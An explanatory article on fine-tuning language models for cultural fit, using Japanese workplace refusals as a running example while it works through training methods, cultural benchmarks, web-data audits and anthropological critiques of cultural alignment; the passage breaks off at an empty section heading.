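# Culturally situated fine-tuning of language models: genre, pragmatics and norms

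## Culture, genre, pragmatics and fine-tuning explained

Culturally situated fine-tuning means further training a language model on examples that reflect a particular community's ways of writing, speaking and behaving. A language model is a program that produces text by predicting one token (a word or a piece of a word) after another. The large models of 2026 write grammatical sentences in dozens of languages, but those sentences can still strike readers as foreign or rude. Researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computing that deals with human language, work on this problem and borrow heavily from linguistics and anthropology.

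### A refusal at the office

A supervisor in a Japanese office asks an employee to discuss a work problem over dinner that evening. The employee has other plans and emails back *Konban wa ikemasen*, "I can't go this evening." The Japanese is correct and the verb has its polite ending, but the supervisor may well find the reply rude.

*ビジネス・コミュニケーションにおける「断り」のストラテジー* (Yotsuya 四谷, 2019) compares refusals in Japanese and English. Yotsuya gave much the same situation to 55 Japanese and 55 Western employees of multinational companies in Japan, who wrote how they would decline the request from a superior, a colleague or a subordinate. In one sample reply, the writer apologises, mentions a small engagement without saying what it is, trails off, offers any time from tomorrow, and trails off again.

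*Designing LLMs for cultural sensitivity* (Tenzer, Abidi and Feuerriegel, 2025) explains that Japanese subordinates show deference through indirectness, honorifics and frequent apologies, so a short, direct refusal can look brusque or presumptuous. *How to Decline Requests* (Kaneniwa, Kim and colleagues, 2017) compares emails in which 30 native speakers and 90 learners of Japanese turned down a request for a translation. The native speakers wrote phrases such as *dekisoo ni nai* (roughly, "it doesn't look as if I'll be able to"), while plain *dekinai* ("I can't") was common among the learners. The comparison covers wording and does not test how readers reacted. Yotsuya repeats the claim that learners come across as rude from a 1993 study of Americans learning Japanese, but that claim is also an inference from what the learners wrote.

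A model that writes the short email could be missing quite different things, but grammar and vocabulary are not among them. It may also have the relevant factual knowledge. A model may correctly state that a *kachō* is a section chief and that employees address superiors by title, and still write the same curt line.

A genre is a recognised kind of text or talk with its own purpose, audience and form. Condolence letters and folktales are genres, and so are Japanese business emails. Tenzer and colleagues describe the form of these emails: the superior's surname and job title, an opening formula such as *osewa ni natte orimasu* (a stock phrase of thanks for the relationship), a closing *yoroshiku onegai itashimasu*, and often the sender's full name. The one-line refusal has none of these, so it would look unfinished even if its message were welcome.

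Register, a related term, means a variety of language tied to a situation of use, though corpus linguists also use it to label kinds of web text. An email to a superior and a speech to clients are different genres, but they may share a formal register, which in Japanese draws on the honorific system called *keigo*. Register may matter a good deal here. In *「断り」行為において好感と不快感を決定する要因は何か*, Murai studied what makes a Japanese refusal leave a good or bad impression and found that, between people of unequal rank, the level of speech mattered more than the refusal strategy.

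Pragmatics is how people convey and understand more than the literal meaning of their words, depending on who speaks to whom and where. Its basic unit is the speech act, an action performed by speaking, such as requesting, refusing or apologising. For example, a Japanese speaker who says *chotto…* (literally "a little") and stops has politely declined. In Yotsuya's data, the Japanese employees broke off refusals this way 13 times and the English speakers never did, though Yotsuya acknowledges that English grammar may leave less room for it. In *Interpretable Cross-Lingual Alignment in Small Language Models*, Braun (2026) built a test around the same phenomenon. The task is to complete a refusal in context, and the wrong answers include direct refusals that are "grammatical but socially inappropriate".

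A norm is a shared expectation about what one should do in a given situation, such as whether a subordinate may decline a request at all, whether declining calls for an apology, and how much of one's private life to disclose. Yotsuya's two groups differed on disclosure. Of the 98 reasons the Japanese employees gave, 10 were detailed, compared with 27 of the English speakers' 115. Yotsuya suggests that the English speakers gave details to show sincerity, while the Japanese feared that describing a private engagement in detail would hurt the person asking for help.

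Norms and pragmatics are easily confused. The linguist Jenny Thomas distinguished them in 1983, and Takahashi (2000) takes up the distinction in *Transfer in Interlanguage Pragmatics*. Pragmalinguistic failure occurs when a speaker attaches the wrong force to an expression, as when someone says *kekkō desu* to mean "no, thank you" and is heard as dismissive. Sociopragmatic failure comes from a different idea of what behaviour is appropriate. For example, a speaker may see no need to apologise to a superior. The two probably call for different training examples. A list of polite formulas might correct the first, but it would do little for a model that uses them in the wrong situations.

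Cultural alignment is the fit between a model's behaviour and the meanings, values and expectations of a particular community. Some researchers define it more narrowly, as a match between a model's stated views and those of a group. Pawar, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Survey of Cultural Awareness in Language Models*, prefer the wider term "cultural awareness", which includes recognising a task's social context and interpreting the task accordingly. On their account, a model must also work out whether culture is relevant to the task, as it is to detecting hate speech but not to arithmetic. Others ask for thick description, the anthropologist Clifford Geertz's term for an account of what an action means to the people involved.

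### Two ways of dividing up culture

Hershcovich, Frank and colleagues (2022), in *Challenges and Strategies in Cross-Cultural NLP*, describe four places where language and culture meet.

Linguistic form and style is how people put things. Polish speakers can offer help with an imperative, but this sounds rude in English, so English speakers ask a question instead. Common ground is the knowledge that members of a community can assume they share. It includes how they categorize the world, such as whether a Danish *kop* is a cup or a mug, and common sense about things like how a wedding proceeds. Aboutness is what people care to talk about. NLP researchers have long used beer reviews to test whether software can detect a writer's opinion, but these reviews mean little where nobody drinks beer. Objectives, or values, are what people strive for and consider good. They shape norms, so the same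 beer review may offend people where religion forbids alcohol.

Hershcovich and colleagues admit that these categories overlap. Levels of formality in Japanese, for example, are a matter of style but also reflect a hierarchy. Hershcovich and colleagues also raise a harder problem about values, which they do not claim to solve. It is reasonable both to respect a community's values and to protect the people whom some of those values hurt, but these aims can conflict.

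The refusal email fits this scheme fairly well. Its bluntness falls under form and style, and the duty to apologise falls under values. Genre has no separate category, because the conventions of a business email cover both how to phrase things and what to mention. *Culturally Aware and Adapted NLP* (2024) offers another taxonomy that handles speech acts better, listing "communicative goals" such as requests, apologies and persuasion among the linguistic elements of culture.

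A second classification sorts what researchers collect and test as culture. AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues (2025) proposed it in *Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens* after closely reading 20 benchmarks (standard tests for models).

- Culture as knowledge: facts, traditions and symbols that one can recall, such as foods and holidays.
- Culture as preference: moral, social or political attitudes that a group is supposed to share, usually taken from surveys.
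- Culture as dynamics: meaning that people make in a particular situation, which shifts with speaker, audience and occasion.
- Culture as bias: the stereotypes about groups that a model's output repeats or reinforces.

The term *kachō* belongs to knowledge, and a belief that subordinates should defer belongs to preference. The trailing *chotto…* belongs to dynamics because its meaning depends on who says it to whom. A model that wrote every Japanese character as a bowing salaryman would show bias. AlKhamissi and colleagues openly favor dynamics. They trace the knowledge view to an older anthropology that catalogued traits, and repeat the complaint that survey averages give a "thin" picture that omits disagreement within the group. They also acknowledge that surveys persist because they allow comparison across many populations and models.

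### Countries and languages as stand-ins

Most work in the field doesn't define culture directly. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026) notes that researchers usually use region and language as proxies, or topics such as food and etiquette. These proxies are practical because the language of web text can be detected, surveys record respondents' countries, and researchers can quickly recruit annotators (the people who write or label examples) by nationality. In *Toward Culturally Grounded Natural Language Processing*, Bagheri Nezhad (2026) calls the use of proxies unavoidable to some extent and suggests treating each one as a partial indicator of culture.

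Language is an imperfect proxy for culture. English speakers do not share one worldview, and a fairly homogeneous culture can span several languages, as in Hershcovich and colleagues' example of the Nordic countries. A model trained on "Spanish" mixes the cultures of Spain and Argentina. AlKhamissi and colleagues also warn that researchers often treat one annotator as representative of a whole culture.

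The label "Japanese" can hide large differences between groups of speakers. Earlier studies, mostly of students, had found that Japanese speakers refused vaguely. Among the office workers Yotsuya studied, both Japanese employees and English speakers rarely refused flatly or insisted that they were in the right (20 and 17 uses, respectively). Yotsuya takes this as a sign that the Japanese employees are more direct. The counts are weak evidence for that, but they don't show the reticence that the stereotype predicts. Yotsuya suggests that the results differ from earlier ones because students differ from employees, and campuses from offices. An earlier study that Yotsuya cites found that Japanese speakers became more direct with people close to them, and Americans less so. A training set built on the rule "Japanese people refuse indirectly" could therefore teach a model to sound oddly stiff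 with a friend.

### How a model acquires its behaviour

Developers train a model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict each next token in an enormous body of text by adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its output. All later training is called post-training. *The Culture Funnel* (Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues, 2026) lists typical public data for each stage: CulturaX, a cleaned collection of web pages in many languages, for pretraining; Dolci Instruct, a set of instructions partly written by machines, for the next stage; and UltraFeedback, user prompts with feedback from an AI system, for preference training. Many developers now add a stage of training on worked reasoning, mostly in mathematics and code.

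Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is further training on example prompts paired with the desired responses. It lowers this quantity, the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i}\log \pi_\theta\left(y_{i,t}\mid x_i,\, y_{i,<t}\right)$$

θ is the model's weights and N is the number of examples. The i-th example has a prompt x_i and a desired response y_i of T_i tokens. The t-th token of that response is y_{i,t}, and the tokens before it are y_{i,<t}. The term π_θ(…) is the probability that the model gives to the right next token, and log is the natural logarithm. If a response has two tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5 and 0.25, its loss is 0.69 + 1.39 = 2.08. Raising the second probability to 0.5 lowers the loss to 1.39.

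SFT on good refusals would make good refusals likelier. It never shows the model a bad one, however, and the curt email differs from the good one in ways that are easy to miss. Preference training supplies the contrast. In Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), each example is a prompt with two responses, one marked better, and training raises the relative probability of the better one:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i^{+}\mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i^{+}\mid x_i)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i^{-}\mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i^{-}\mid x_i)}\right]\right)$$

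The better response is y_i⁺ and the worse is y_i⁻. The probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities. π_θ is the model in training, and π_ref is the reference, a frozen copy of the model made before DPO began. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The positive number β controls how far the model moves from the reference. When β is large, a small departure is enough to make the loss low. The symbols θ, N, x_i and log are defined as before.

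To see one step, imagine a model that can answer the supervisor in only two ways. It gives the indirect refusal (marked better) a probability of 0.2 and the blunt one 0.8. It computes these from internal scores, 0 for the indirect refusal and 1.386 for the blunt one, by raising e to each score and dividing each result by the sum of both results. Let β be 0.5.

1. At the start the model equals its reference, so both fractions are 1 and both logarithms 0. The loss is −log σ(0) = 0.693.
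2. The slope of the loss is −β × σ(0) = −0.25 for the indirect reply's score and +0.25 for the blunt one's.
3. With a learning rate of 2 (far larger than in practice, to make the change visible), the indirect score rises by 0.5 to 0.5 and the blunt score falls by 0.5 to 0.886.
4. The probabilities are now about 0.405 and 0.595. The bracket in the formula equals log(0.405/0.2) − log(0.595/0.8), which comes to 1.0, and the loss is −log σ(0.5) = 0.474.

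The next update would be weaker, with a slope of about 0.19, because DPO has already moved the model partway toward the preferred reply. The model is still more likely to give the blunt reply, but by a smaller margin than before. In a real model, where countless other replies are possible, the loss can fall while both responses become less likely, as long as the probability of the worse one falls proportionally more.

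A long response almost always has a lower total probability than a short one because more token probabilities are multiplied together, and polite Japanese refusals tend to be long. When Braun compared raw probabilities, the indirect answers were longer on average, which counted against them. DPO removes this initial disadvantage by dividing each response's probability by its probability under the reference model, so that each response is compared with its own starting point. A person or another model still has to label which refusal is better, and that label reflects a particular idea of how one speaks to a superior.

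Either method can change all of a model's weights, or only an adapter. The usual kind is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a small set of added weights that developers train while the main model stays fixed. Take a weight matrix W with d rows and k columns. LoRA leaves W alone and adds the product of two thin matrices:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

W′ is the matrix the adapted model uses. B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and k columns, r is a small number such as 8, and α is a fixed scaling factor. B usually starts at zero, so training begins from the unaltered model. TinySwallow-1.5B, the small Japanese model that Braun studied, has an internal width of 1,536, and a square matrix of that width has about 2.36 million weights. An adapter for that matrix with r = 8 trains only 24,576 weights, roughly one per cent as many. Because W never changes, a developer can switch the adapter off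 to restore the original model, or keep separate adapters for separate communities.

### Three standard instruments

Experiments on cultural training often use the World Values Survey (WVS), an international questionnaire on beliefs and values such as religion, family and trust. Researchers compare a model's answers with those of a country's respondents, and some also turn the survey into training data. Tenzer and colleagues point out that such comparisons are limited, because a model might endorse steep hierarchy on a questionnaire and still write a blunt workplace email.

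NormAd contains short stories about everyday etiquette in 75 countries, and the model must judge whether the behaviour in them is acceptable. BLEnD contains questions about everyday cultural facts, such as what people in a given place commonly eat.

The same test can fall into different categories of the four-way division. AlKhamissi and colleagues place NormAd under preference because it checks agreement with a group's aggregated judgements, while Sahu and colleagues adopt the same scheme but use NormAd as their example of dynamics. AlKhamissi and colleagues also place BLEnD under both knowledge and dynamics. Two experiments that both report a gain in "cultural dynamics" may therefore have measured different abilities.

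## What more multilingual text adds and what it leaves out

Training on more text in a language teaches a model something about its speakers, provided they wrote the text themselves. The clearest evidence comes from *MultiSynt/MT* (2026), which compares four models that differ only in their Norwegian pretraining data. Two were trained on native Norwegian web pages and two on machine translations of English text. The models trained on native text scored higher throughout training on a test of Norwegian idioms and a local quiz, but the models trained on translations pulled ahead late in training on Norwegian versions of two standard English tests. This is roughly what one would expect, since translated text carries English content.

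Translations can still be useful in the first stage of pretraining. *Scaling, Simplification, and Adaptation* (2025), which covers small models of 124 to 774 million parameters, reports that where native text is scarce, pretraining on translations and then on native text often works better than pretraining on native text alone. It recommends translating training examples for tasks such as sentiment analysis and reserving native annotators for culturally sensitive tasks, such as detecting toxic language.

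Idioms and quiz answers are cultural knowledge, and a model doesn't always gain even that when it gets better at a language. *The Masked Advantage* (2026) examines five public models, each adapted to one language other than English. All five narrowed the gap in proficiency between that language and English. The Greek and Polish models also improved on a measure of how much cultural knowledge a model can access in the local language, but the Persian and Arabic models fell slightly below the baseline. Because the baseline was an average of general models, some of these differences may have existed before the adaptation.

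### Language skill and survey answers

Values are a harder case. Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025), in *Multilingual != Multicultural*, asked whether models that handle a language better also match its speakers' values better. They chose 35 topics, such as divorce and confidence in the press, from the World Values Survey and its European counterpart. Each prompt told the model to imagine a researcher interviewing ten representative citizens about a topic and to summarise their replies. The prompts named no country, so the language (English, Danish, Dutch or Portuguese) was the only clue to who the citizens were.

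GPT-3.5 Turbo then marked each imagined reply as for or against. The share in favour, topic by topic, forms a profile, and its correlation with the profile of real respondents is the alignment score. The models were Google's Gemma 2 in three sizes (2, 9 and 27 billion weights) and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o. The regression amounts to this:

$$\text{CA}_i = \alpha_{j[i]} + \beta_{\text{cons}}\,C_i + \beta_{f,l}\,M_i + \varepsilon_i$$

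CA_i is the alignment score in observation i, and α_{j[i]} is a baseline for the model j behind that observation. C_i is self-consistency, the correlation between a model's stances when the same topics come up again. M_i is the model's average score on ordinary benchmarks in the language. Its slope, β_{f,l}, differs by model family f and language l. β_cons is the effect of consistency, and ε_i is the remaining error. A positive β_{f,l} means alignment rises with skill in the language.

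For Gemma the slope was positive in all four languages. For the OpenAI models it was positive in English (0.11), statistically indistinguishable from zero in Portuguese (0.089) and Danish (0.009), and negative in Dutch (−0.19). Rystrøm and colleagues suggest that skill helps a weak model, but that beyond some threshold other things matter more. That is plausible, since the smallest Gemma scored only 11.5 per cent on a test of Danish idioms, against 82 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. But each slope rests on three models, so one odd model could tilt it. The measure of skill also isn't purely local, because two of the four Dutch benchmarks are machine translations from English.

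Self-consistency had a much larger coefficient, 0.62. This is partly arithmetic, because answers that vary at random can't correlate strongly with anything, so an apparent gain in alignment may only be a drop in noise. The models were less consistent than resampled groups of survey respondents (0.66 to 0.84), and the best alignment scores were only around 0.4.

Writing in a language also did not reliably make a model match the values of the country where it is spoken. Five of the six models matched American values better than local ones in Dutch, three did in Danish, and none did in Portuguese.

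### Local facts in newer models

All six of those models date from 2024 or earlier. *MSQA* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models, most of them much newer, on local facts. Native speakers used local sources to write 1,064 questions in 11 languages, and each question has a single short answer. An audit found direct evidence in English for only 43 of the 913 non-English questions, so recalling English web pages wouldn't help a model much.

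The main score combines the share of all questions that a model answered correctly with the share it answered correctly among those it attempted. Gemini 3.1 Pro came first with 68.7, followed by GPT-5.5 with 55.6, and MiniMax-M2.5 came last with 26.2. General trivia scores were a poor predictor of performance on the native questions. Among the models that Chen and colleagues could compare across tests, a Qwen3.5 model ranked second on both English and Chinese fact questions but eighth on the native ones.

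The low scores are partly by design, because the team tested candidate questions on GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and Doubao and flagged a question for possible revision if any model answered it correctly in more than three of five runs. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest score and was also the model judge, which could suggest bias, but human annotators agreed with 98 per cent of a sample of 600 verdicts, and the rate was the same for its verdicts on its own answers.

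Chen and colleagues see a "locality effect" in the results, meaning that models do best where they have probably had the most training text. The main scores are weak evidence for this, because difficulty varies between languages (the Thai and Portuguese sets are easier, the Japanese one harder) and Gemini did better in French and Russian than in English. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 68.9 in French and 11.3 in Chinese, but it declined to give a definite answer to 39 per cent of all questions, and the previous version, Opus 4.6, scored 43.9 in Chinese. The low Chinese score seems more likely to reflect a change in when the model declines than a sudden loss of knowledge about Chinese history.

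In a more relevant side experiment, CroissantLLM, a French-oriented model with 1.7 billion weights, answered 13.1 per cent of the French questions correctly, against 3.6 per cent for Qwen3-1.7B, a general multilingual model of the same size. There are only 84 French questions, so this is about 11 right answers against 3, and the models differ in more than their data. Still, the result agrees with the Norwegian one.

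### Models built for India

If native text helps, models trained specially for a country should fit that country better. *Fluent but Foreign* (Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues, 2025) tested this on six Indian models and six general ones. Four of the Indian models could each be compared with the general model it started from. The table gives the percentage of correct answers to multiple-choice questions about customs in India and the United States, before and after the Indian fine-tuning.

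| General model | Indian model built on it | Questions on India | Questions on the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Gajendra 7B | 57 → 45 | 69 → 59 |
| Llama 2 7B | Airavata 7B | 57 → 52 | 69 → 70 |
| Gemma 7B | Aryabhatta 8B | 50 → 53 | 82 → 74 |
| Mistral 3.1 24B | Sarvam-M 24B | 81 → 79 | 92 → 87 |

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that regional fine-tuning doesn't reliably add knowledge and can displace it. The first claim seems right, but the evidence for the second is weaker than the reported significance levels suggest, because only 46 questions were about India. A change of two or three points is about one question, and it probably counts as significant only because each model answered every question 120 times. Gajendra's loss stands out, at about six questions.

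The values test scored models on 94 survey questions on which Indians and Americans differ, from −1 (fully American) to +1 (fully Indian). No model scored significantly towards the Indian end. Sarvam-M scored about −0.22, closer to the American end than the Mistral model it was built on. When asked whether military rule would be a good way to govern, it assigned 98 per cent probability to "very bad", an answer that 63 per cent of Americans and 17 per cent of Indians gave. Translating both questions and instructions into Hindi moved the Indian models' scores by only 0.06 on average. On a two-dimensional map built from ten World Values Survey questions, every Indian model under the default prompts was further from India than the average American was.

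Agarwal and colleagues had 115 Indian participants write short pieces on subjects such as a favourite festival, some unaided and others with suggestions from GPT-4o or Sarvam-M. Both models' suggestions introduced Westernised or exoticised phrasing.

They attribute this to a shortage of culturally grounded data, especially for pretraining, but they didn't vary the data, so the explanation is a conjecture.

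### What the raw web contains

Al Ghussin, Gavaller and colleagues (2026) provide a partial check in *FineWeb-CLaR*. They examined FineWeb and FineWeb-2, two open collections that together hold 30.9 billion web documents, and were able to infer a region from the web address for 26 per cent of them. They sampled documents from 5,954 language-region pairs, grouped them into topics, and matched each topic to one of the 14 categories in the taxonomy of *Culturally Aware and Adapted NLP*.

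Crossing those categories with 19 world regions gives 266 combinations, all of which had at least 50 documents. The 277 cultural benchmarks together missed 56 of these combinations, many of them in the Caribbean and Central America. Every region therefore has some raw material, but 50 documents out of 30.9 billion is a very low threshold, and the amounts differ between regions by a factor of more than a hundred. Coverage is worse for smaller communities, such as Chichewa speakers in Malawi, whose pages came to 546 documents, too few to reach the threshold in any category.

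The audit also measures how much topics differ between locales that share a language. On a distance scale where 0 means identical, the topic profiles of Egyptian and Moroccan pages in Arabic differed by 0.079, and those of Indian and American pages in English by 0.071. Random halves of a single locale's pages nearly always differed by less than 0.002.

The category labels are not very reliable. Two annotators who matched topics to categories reached a kappa of 0.25 (0 is chance, 1 is perfect agreement), and the automatic labels agreed with their consensus on only 22 per cent of topics. A third of the pairings also took more than half of their documents from a single website. The coverage counts held when Al Ghussin and colleagues randomly reassigned labels to mimic this error rate, but finer claims about which region writes about what probably wouldn't. Telling whether a page is a recipe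 or a sermon would also require register labels, because topics don't identify genre.

### The culture funnel

Cultural material might thin out after pretraining. In an August 2026 summary of *The Culture Funnel*, Sahu and colleagues at the AI company Cohere's research lab say that cultural signals "get lost in post-training data". They used Cohere's model Command A to tag 5.6 million items from ten datasets by culture, domain, task, place and language. The culture tags were the four categories of AlKhamissi and colleagues plus a general one for things like holidays, food and currency.

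These are the shares for one popular dataset at each stage. The last column follows from their counts for each domain.

| Stage | Dataset | Cultural share | Mathematics, as share of items | Cultural share without mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | CulturaX sample | 65% | 0.1% | 65% |
| SFT | Dolci Instruct | 12% | 42% | 18.4% |
| Alignment (preference training) | UltraFeedback | 18% | 4% | 18.7% |
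| Reasoning | OpenThoughts | 0.8% | 89% | 1.9% |

Sahu and colleagues also added languages to each dataset one at a time, from the largest to the smallest. New places kept appearing, but the cultural share soon levelled off. Translated material, such as multilingual mathematics problems, adds languages without adding places. Some places also appeared far more often than others. The 50 most frequent in the cultural part of the pretraining sample included only one African and one South American country. Among cultural documents in Portuguese with an identifiable place, 74 per cent concerned Brazil and 11 per cent Portugal. In every dataset, most cultural items were facts or passing references. Far fewer concerned preferences or how people behave with one another.

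The data fit the funnel only loosely. Sahu and colleagues write that alignment data contain less cultural material than SFT data, but their own figures are 18 per cent for alignment data and 12 per cent for SFT data. Mathematics accounts for almost all of this difference, as the table shows. Without it, the two datasets have nearly the same share, and only the reasoning data remain far below.

The share of cultural content falls most after pretraining. Sahu and colleagues attribute this largely to the shift towards technical subjects, but that shift explains only part of the fall. If the SFT dataset had the pretraining sample's mix of domains but kept its own rate of cultural content within each domain, about 26 per cent of it would be cultural. If the pretraining sample had the SFT dataset's mix of domains, its cultural share would drop to about 35 per cent. Both calculations leave a large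 gap between texts on the same subjects. For example, in the humanities and arts, 88 per cent of web documents count as cultural, compared with 49 per cent of SFT prompts.

Much of what remains could be a measurement artefact. Command A processed whole documents of up to 5,000 tokens from the pretraining data, but only the users' prompts from the later stages. A long web page is much more likely to mention a festival or a town than a one-line question is. The pretraining sample also includes 100,000 documents in English and up to 10,000 in each other language, so English makes up only about an eighth of it.

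Another problem is that the tagging rules leave out much of what went wrong in the refusal email. A language by itself doesn't make a prompt cultural. A request for a formal email to "my boss in Korea" counts as culture, but the same request typed in Korean, with no mention of the country, probably doesn't, even though a model could learn just as much from it about how Koreans write to their superiors. Yet 95 per cent of translation requests count, even when the text has nothing to do with local life.

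Human annotators didn't agree much either. In each of seven language sets, three native speakers tagged 100 prompts. Their agreement on culture, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (0 for chance, 1 for perfect), ranged from 0.24 in French to 0.57 in Korean. Command A's agreement with the majority ranged from 0.11 in traditional Chinese to 0.61 in Hindi. Sahu and colleagues attribute the low agreement to the ambiguity of culture and argue that the tags still work for large-scale trends. That is fair for a contrast as large as 65 per cent against 0.8, but less convincing for 12 against 18.

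Low shares after pretraining are also avoidable. The Aya dataset, a set of instructions from an international community of contributors, is 68 per cent cultural, and PRISM, a set of conversations for preference training, is 50 per cent. ShareLM, a collection of real conversations with AI systems, is 24 per cent. The four datasets in the table show that popular post-training datasets lean heavily towards mathematics and technical work, so a developer who relies on them will give a model few culturally marked prompts. Because the four come from separate projects, they don't show what happened to any one model.

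### Filtering and labelling the training data

Sahu and colleagues then tested two uses of their tags on Tiny Aya, a multilingual model with 3.35 billion parameters. The training set had 3.1 million examples, which they made by translating 50,000 English prompts from Dolci into 66 languages.

For the filtering experiment, they took Tiny Aya Global, which was already fine-tuned, and trained it further on only the 15 per cent of examples with a culture tag. For the labelling experiment, they started from Tiny Aya Base, which had not been fine-tuned, and trained it on all the examples. They added labels for culture, domain, task, place and language to the end of the prompt and the start of the response, and dropped many of these labels at random so that the model could also work without them. They compared the result with the same base model trained on the same examples without labels.

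| Test | Tiny Aya Global | Change after filtering | Base model, all data | Change with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NormAd (etiquette) | 70.8 | +0.2 | 65.4 | +8.0 |
| BLEnD (everyday facts) | 32.8 | −0.8 | 30.0 | −1.0 |
| BBQ (stereotypes) | 67.0 | 0.0 | 41.3 | +6.0 |
| MGSM (grade-school mathematics) | 60.1 | −5.0 | 55.1 | 0.0 |
| Global MMLU (general knowledge) | 53.5 | −1.6 | 44.9 | +2.3 |

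The two experiments don't show whether labelling works better than filtering, because they started from different models. Tiny Aya Global had already learned from a larger and better-tuned mixture of data and had less room to improve. Sahu and colleagues did not report results for filtering on the base model or labelling on Tiny Aya Global.

The gain from labels may also have little to do with culture. All five kinds of label were added together, and no run used the culture label alone. A label that marks a prompt as a classification task could easily help on NormAd, where the answer is always yes, no or neither. The worked examples for Command A's culture tags also included some from NormAd and BBQ but none from BLEnD, where the score fell. This may be a coincidence, but it leaves open whether the labels taught the model about etiquette or only how to recognise a NormAd question.

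The gain depends heavily on the prompt. The 8-point gain came from multilingual questions that the model had to answer immediately. With English questions, labelling added 2.8 points and filtering added 3.4. When the model wrote out its reasoning before answering, labelling lowered the score by almost 4 points in both the English and multilingual versions. Perhaps writing the labels is a crude substitute for reasoning and interferes with actual reasoning. All of these figures come from single runs.

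Filtering clearly hurt performance in mathematics and brought little improvement in the main comparison. Sahu and colleagues call the result disappointing compared with earlier studies that fine-tuned on purpose-made cultural data, and suspect that collecting such data works better than filtering a general dataset. The Norwegian experiment suggests a more specific reason. Nearly all of the "cultural" examples in the filtered set were translations of English prompts, so they mostly added English-language culture in 66 more languages.

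## What cultural alignment is said to require

Better examples might have taught Tiny Aya more about etiquette than the filtered set did, but some researchers who draw on anthropology and linguistics doubt that any collection of cultural facts can teach a model how to behave. Their arguments are mostly conceptual, with few experiments, but they matter to anyone building a training set because they imply different things about what it should contain.

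### Twitches, winks and thick outputs

Orlowski, Norhashim and Koh (2025), in *Too Much Alignment; Not Enough Culture*, object to treating culture as a sum of data points. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. People continually enact culture in their dealings with one another, so what an act means depends on its context.
2. Developers collect facts and survey answers sorted by nationality, race or religion, and call a model aligned when its answers resemble a benchmark made from similar lists.
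3. Those items leave out the context that gave the acts their meaning.
4. Adding more of them therefore won't produce alignment.

The central example comes from the anthropologist Clifford Geertz, who took it from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. In *Thick Description*, Geertz describes two boys who each contract their right eyelid. One has a twitch and the other is signalling to a friend with a wink, but a camera would record the same movement. Schmer-Galunder (2026), in *Culture in the Code*, adds that the movement could also be a parody of a wink. A thin description gives only the movement, while a thick description also gives what the boy meant by it and how others would take it. Similarly, a thin description of the trailing *chotto…* is that the speaker said "a little" and stopped, while a thick description includes that the speaker declined and spared both people an outright no.

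Orlowski and colleagues want models to produce "thick outputs", meaning responses that carry such meanings as well as being correct on the surface. Their example is a chatbot that translates accurately and also conveys respect, hierarchy and the right degree of formality. They give three necessary conditions for alignment:

- **Scoped representation.** The model must represent the relevant cultural context well enough for its intended use.
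- **Capacity for thick outputs.** It must be able to produce responses with layered cultural meaning.
- **Anchoring in the prompt.** Its response must reflect the context and intent that the user states or implies.

They limit the scope because they see culture as a fractal, equally intricate at every scale, and think no model could represent all of it. They compare the task to flattening a globe onto a map, which always distorts something.

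The wink example supports a weaker claim than their argument needs. A wink and a twitch look the same on camera, but a written account that includes what the friend did next might distinguish them. Schmer-Galunder retells Geertz's study of Balinese cockfights, where a man may bet much of a year's income at even odds on a plainly outmatched bird. From a log of the bets alone, he would look irrational. Geertz explained the betting by social allegiance and saving face, and a language model can learn from his written explanation. So the third premise holds for trivia questions and survey items but not for text in general. Orlowski and colleagues partly concede this when they urge developers to "surface the implicit" and turn it into structured signals where possible.

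They also complain that developers leave it to the model to define alignment. That seems overstated for post-training, where people define alignment by writing the desired response or labeling the better one. These people may work without a clear standard, which is a real fault.

Schmer-Galunder goes further and considers even the usual call for better data thin, because it still assumes that developers can infer values from behaviour and then optimise for them. Schmer-Galunder offers fieldwork lasting one to three years as the alternative, but admits that this is impractical. *Culture in the Code* is more useful on who should interpret the behaviour, and gives that role to the communities that the system affects.

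### Whether alignment belongs to a model

Orlowski and colleagues infer from their three conditions that cultural alignment is "not a generalisable, model-level property" and has meaning only in individual interactions. They argue that users, not models, attribute cultural meaning to a response, and that the same response may suit one situation but not another.

The premise is right, but the conclusion doesn't follow. A glass breaks only on particular occasions, yet fragility is a property of the glass. Two of their own conditions, representation and capacity, also describe the model and not the conversation. One can write the property down as an average:

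$$A(\theta; D, J) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[a_J(x,y)\big]$$

θ is the model's weights, D is a distribution of situations, x is one situation from it, and y is a response that the model π_θ gives in that situation. The term a_J(x,y) is how well the response fits, from 0 to 1, in the judgement of a group of people J. The symbol 𝔼 means an average. Training changes θ, so it can raise A across a great many interactions at once.

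The argument still shows that A has no value until someone chooses D and J. In a hypothetical example, two models write Japanese refusals. One is always indirect and scores 0.9 with superiors but 0.3 with friends. The other scores 0.6 with superiors and 0.7 with friends. Which model is more aligned depends on who receives the messages. If four in five go to superiors, the indirect model averages 0.78 and the other 0.62. If four in five go to friends, the indirect model averages 0.42 and the other 0.68.

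Bagheri Nezhad, who reviewed more than 50 papers, similarly argues that cultural performance depends partly on how people frame, write and prompt the task, but that targeted training can still shift it. The labelling experiment on Tiny Aya fits this view well, since the same training raised the etiquette score with one kind of prompt and lowered it with another.

An average can also hide a reply that badly offends one person. This is a good reason to conduct the ethnographic studies of real use that Orlowski and colleagues recommend, and to use interpretive tests such as *CURE* (2025), a framework for evaluating "thick" alignment.

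### Facts, stereotypes and localization

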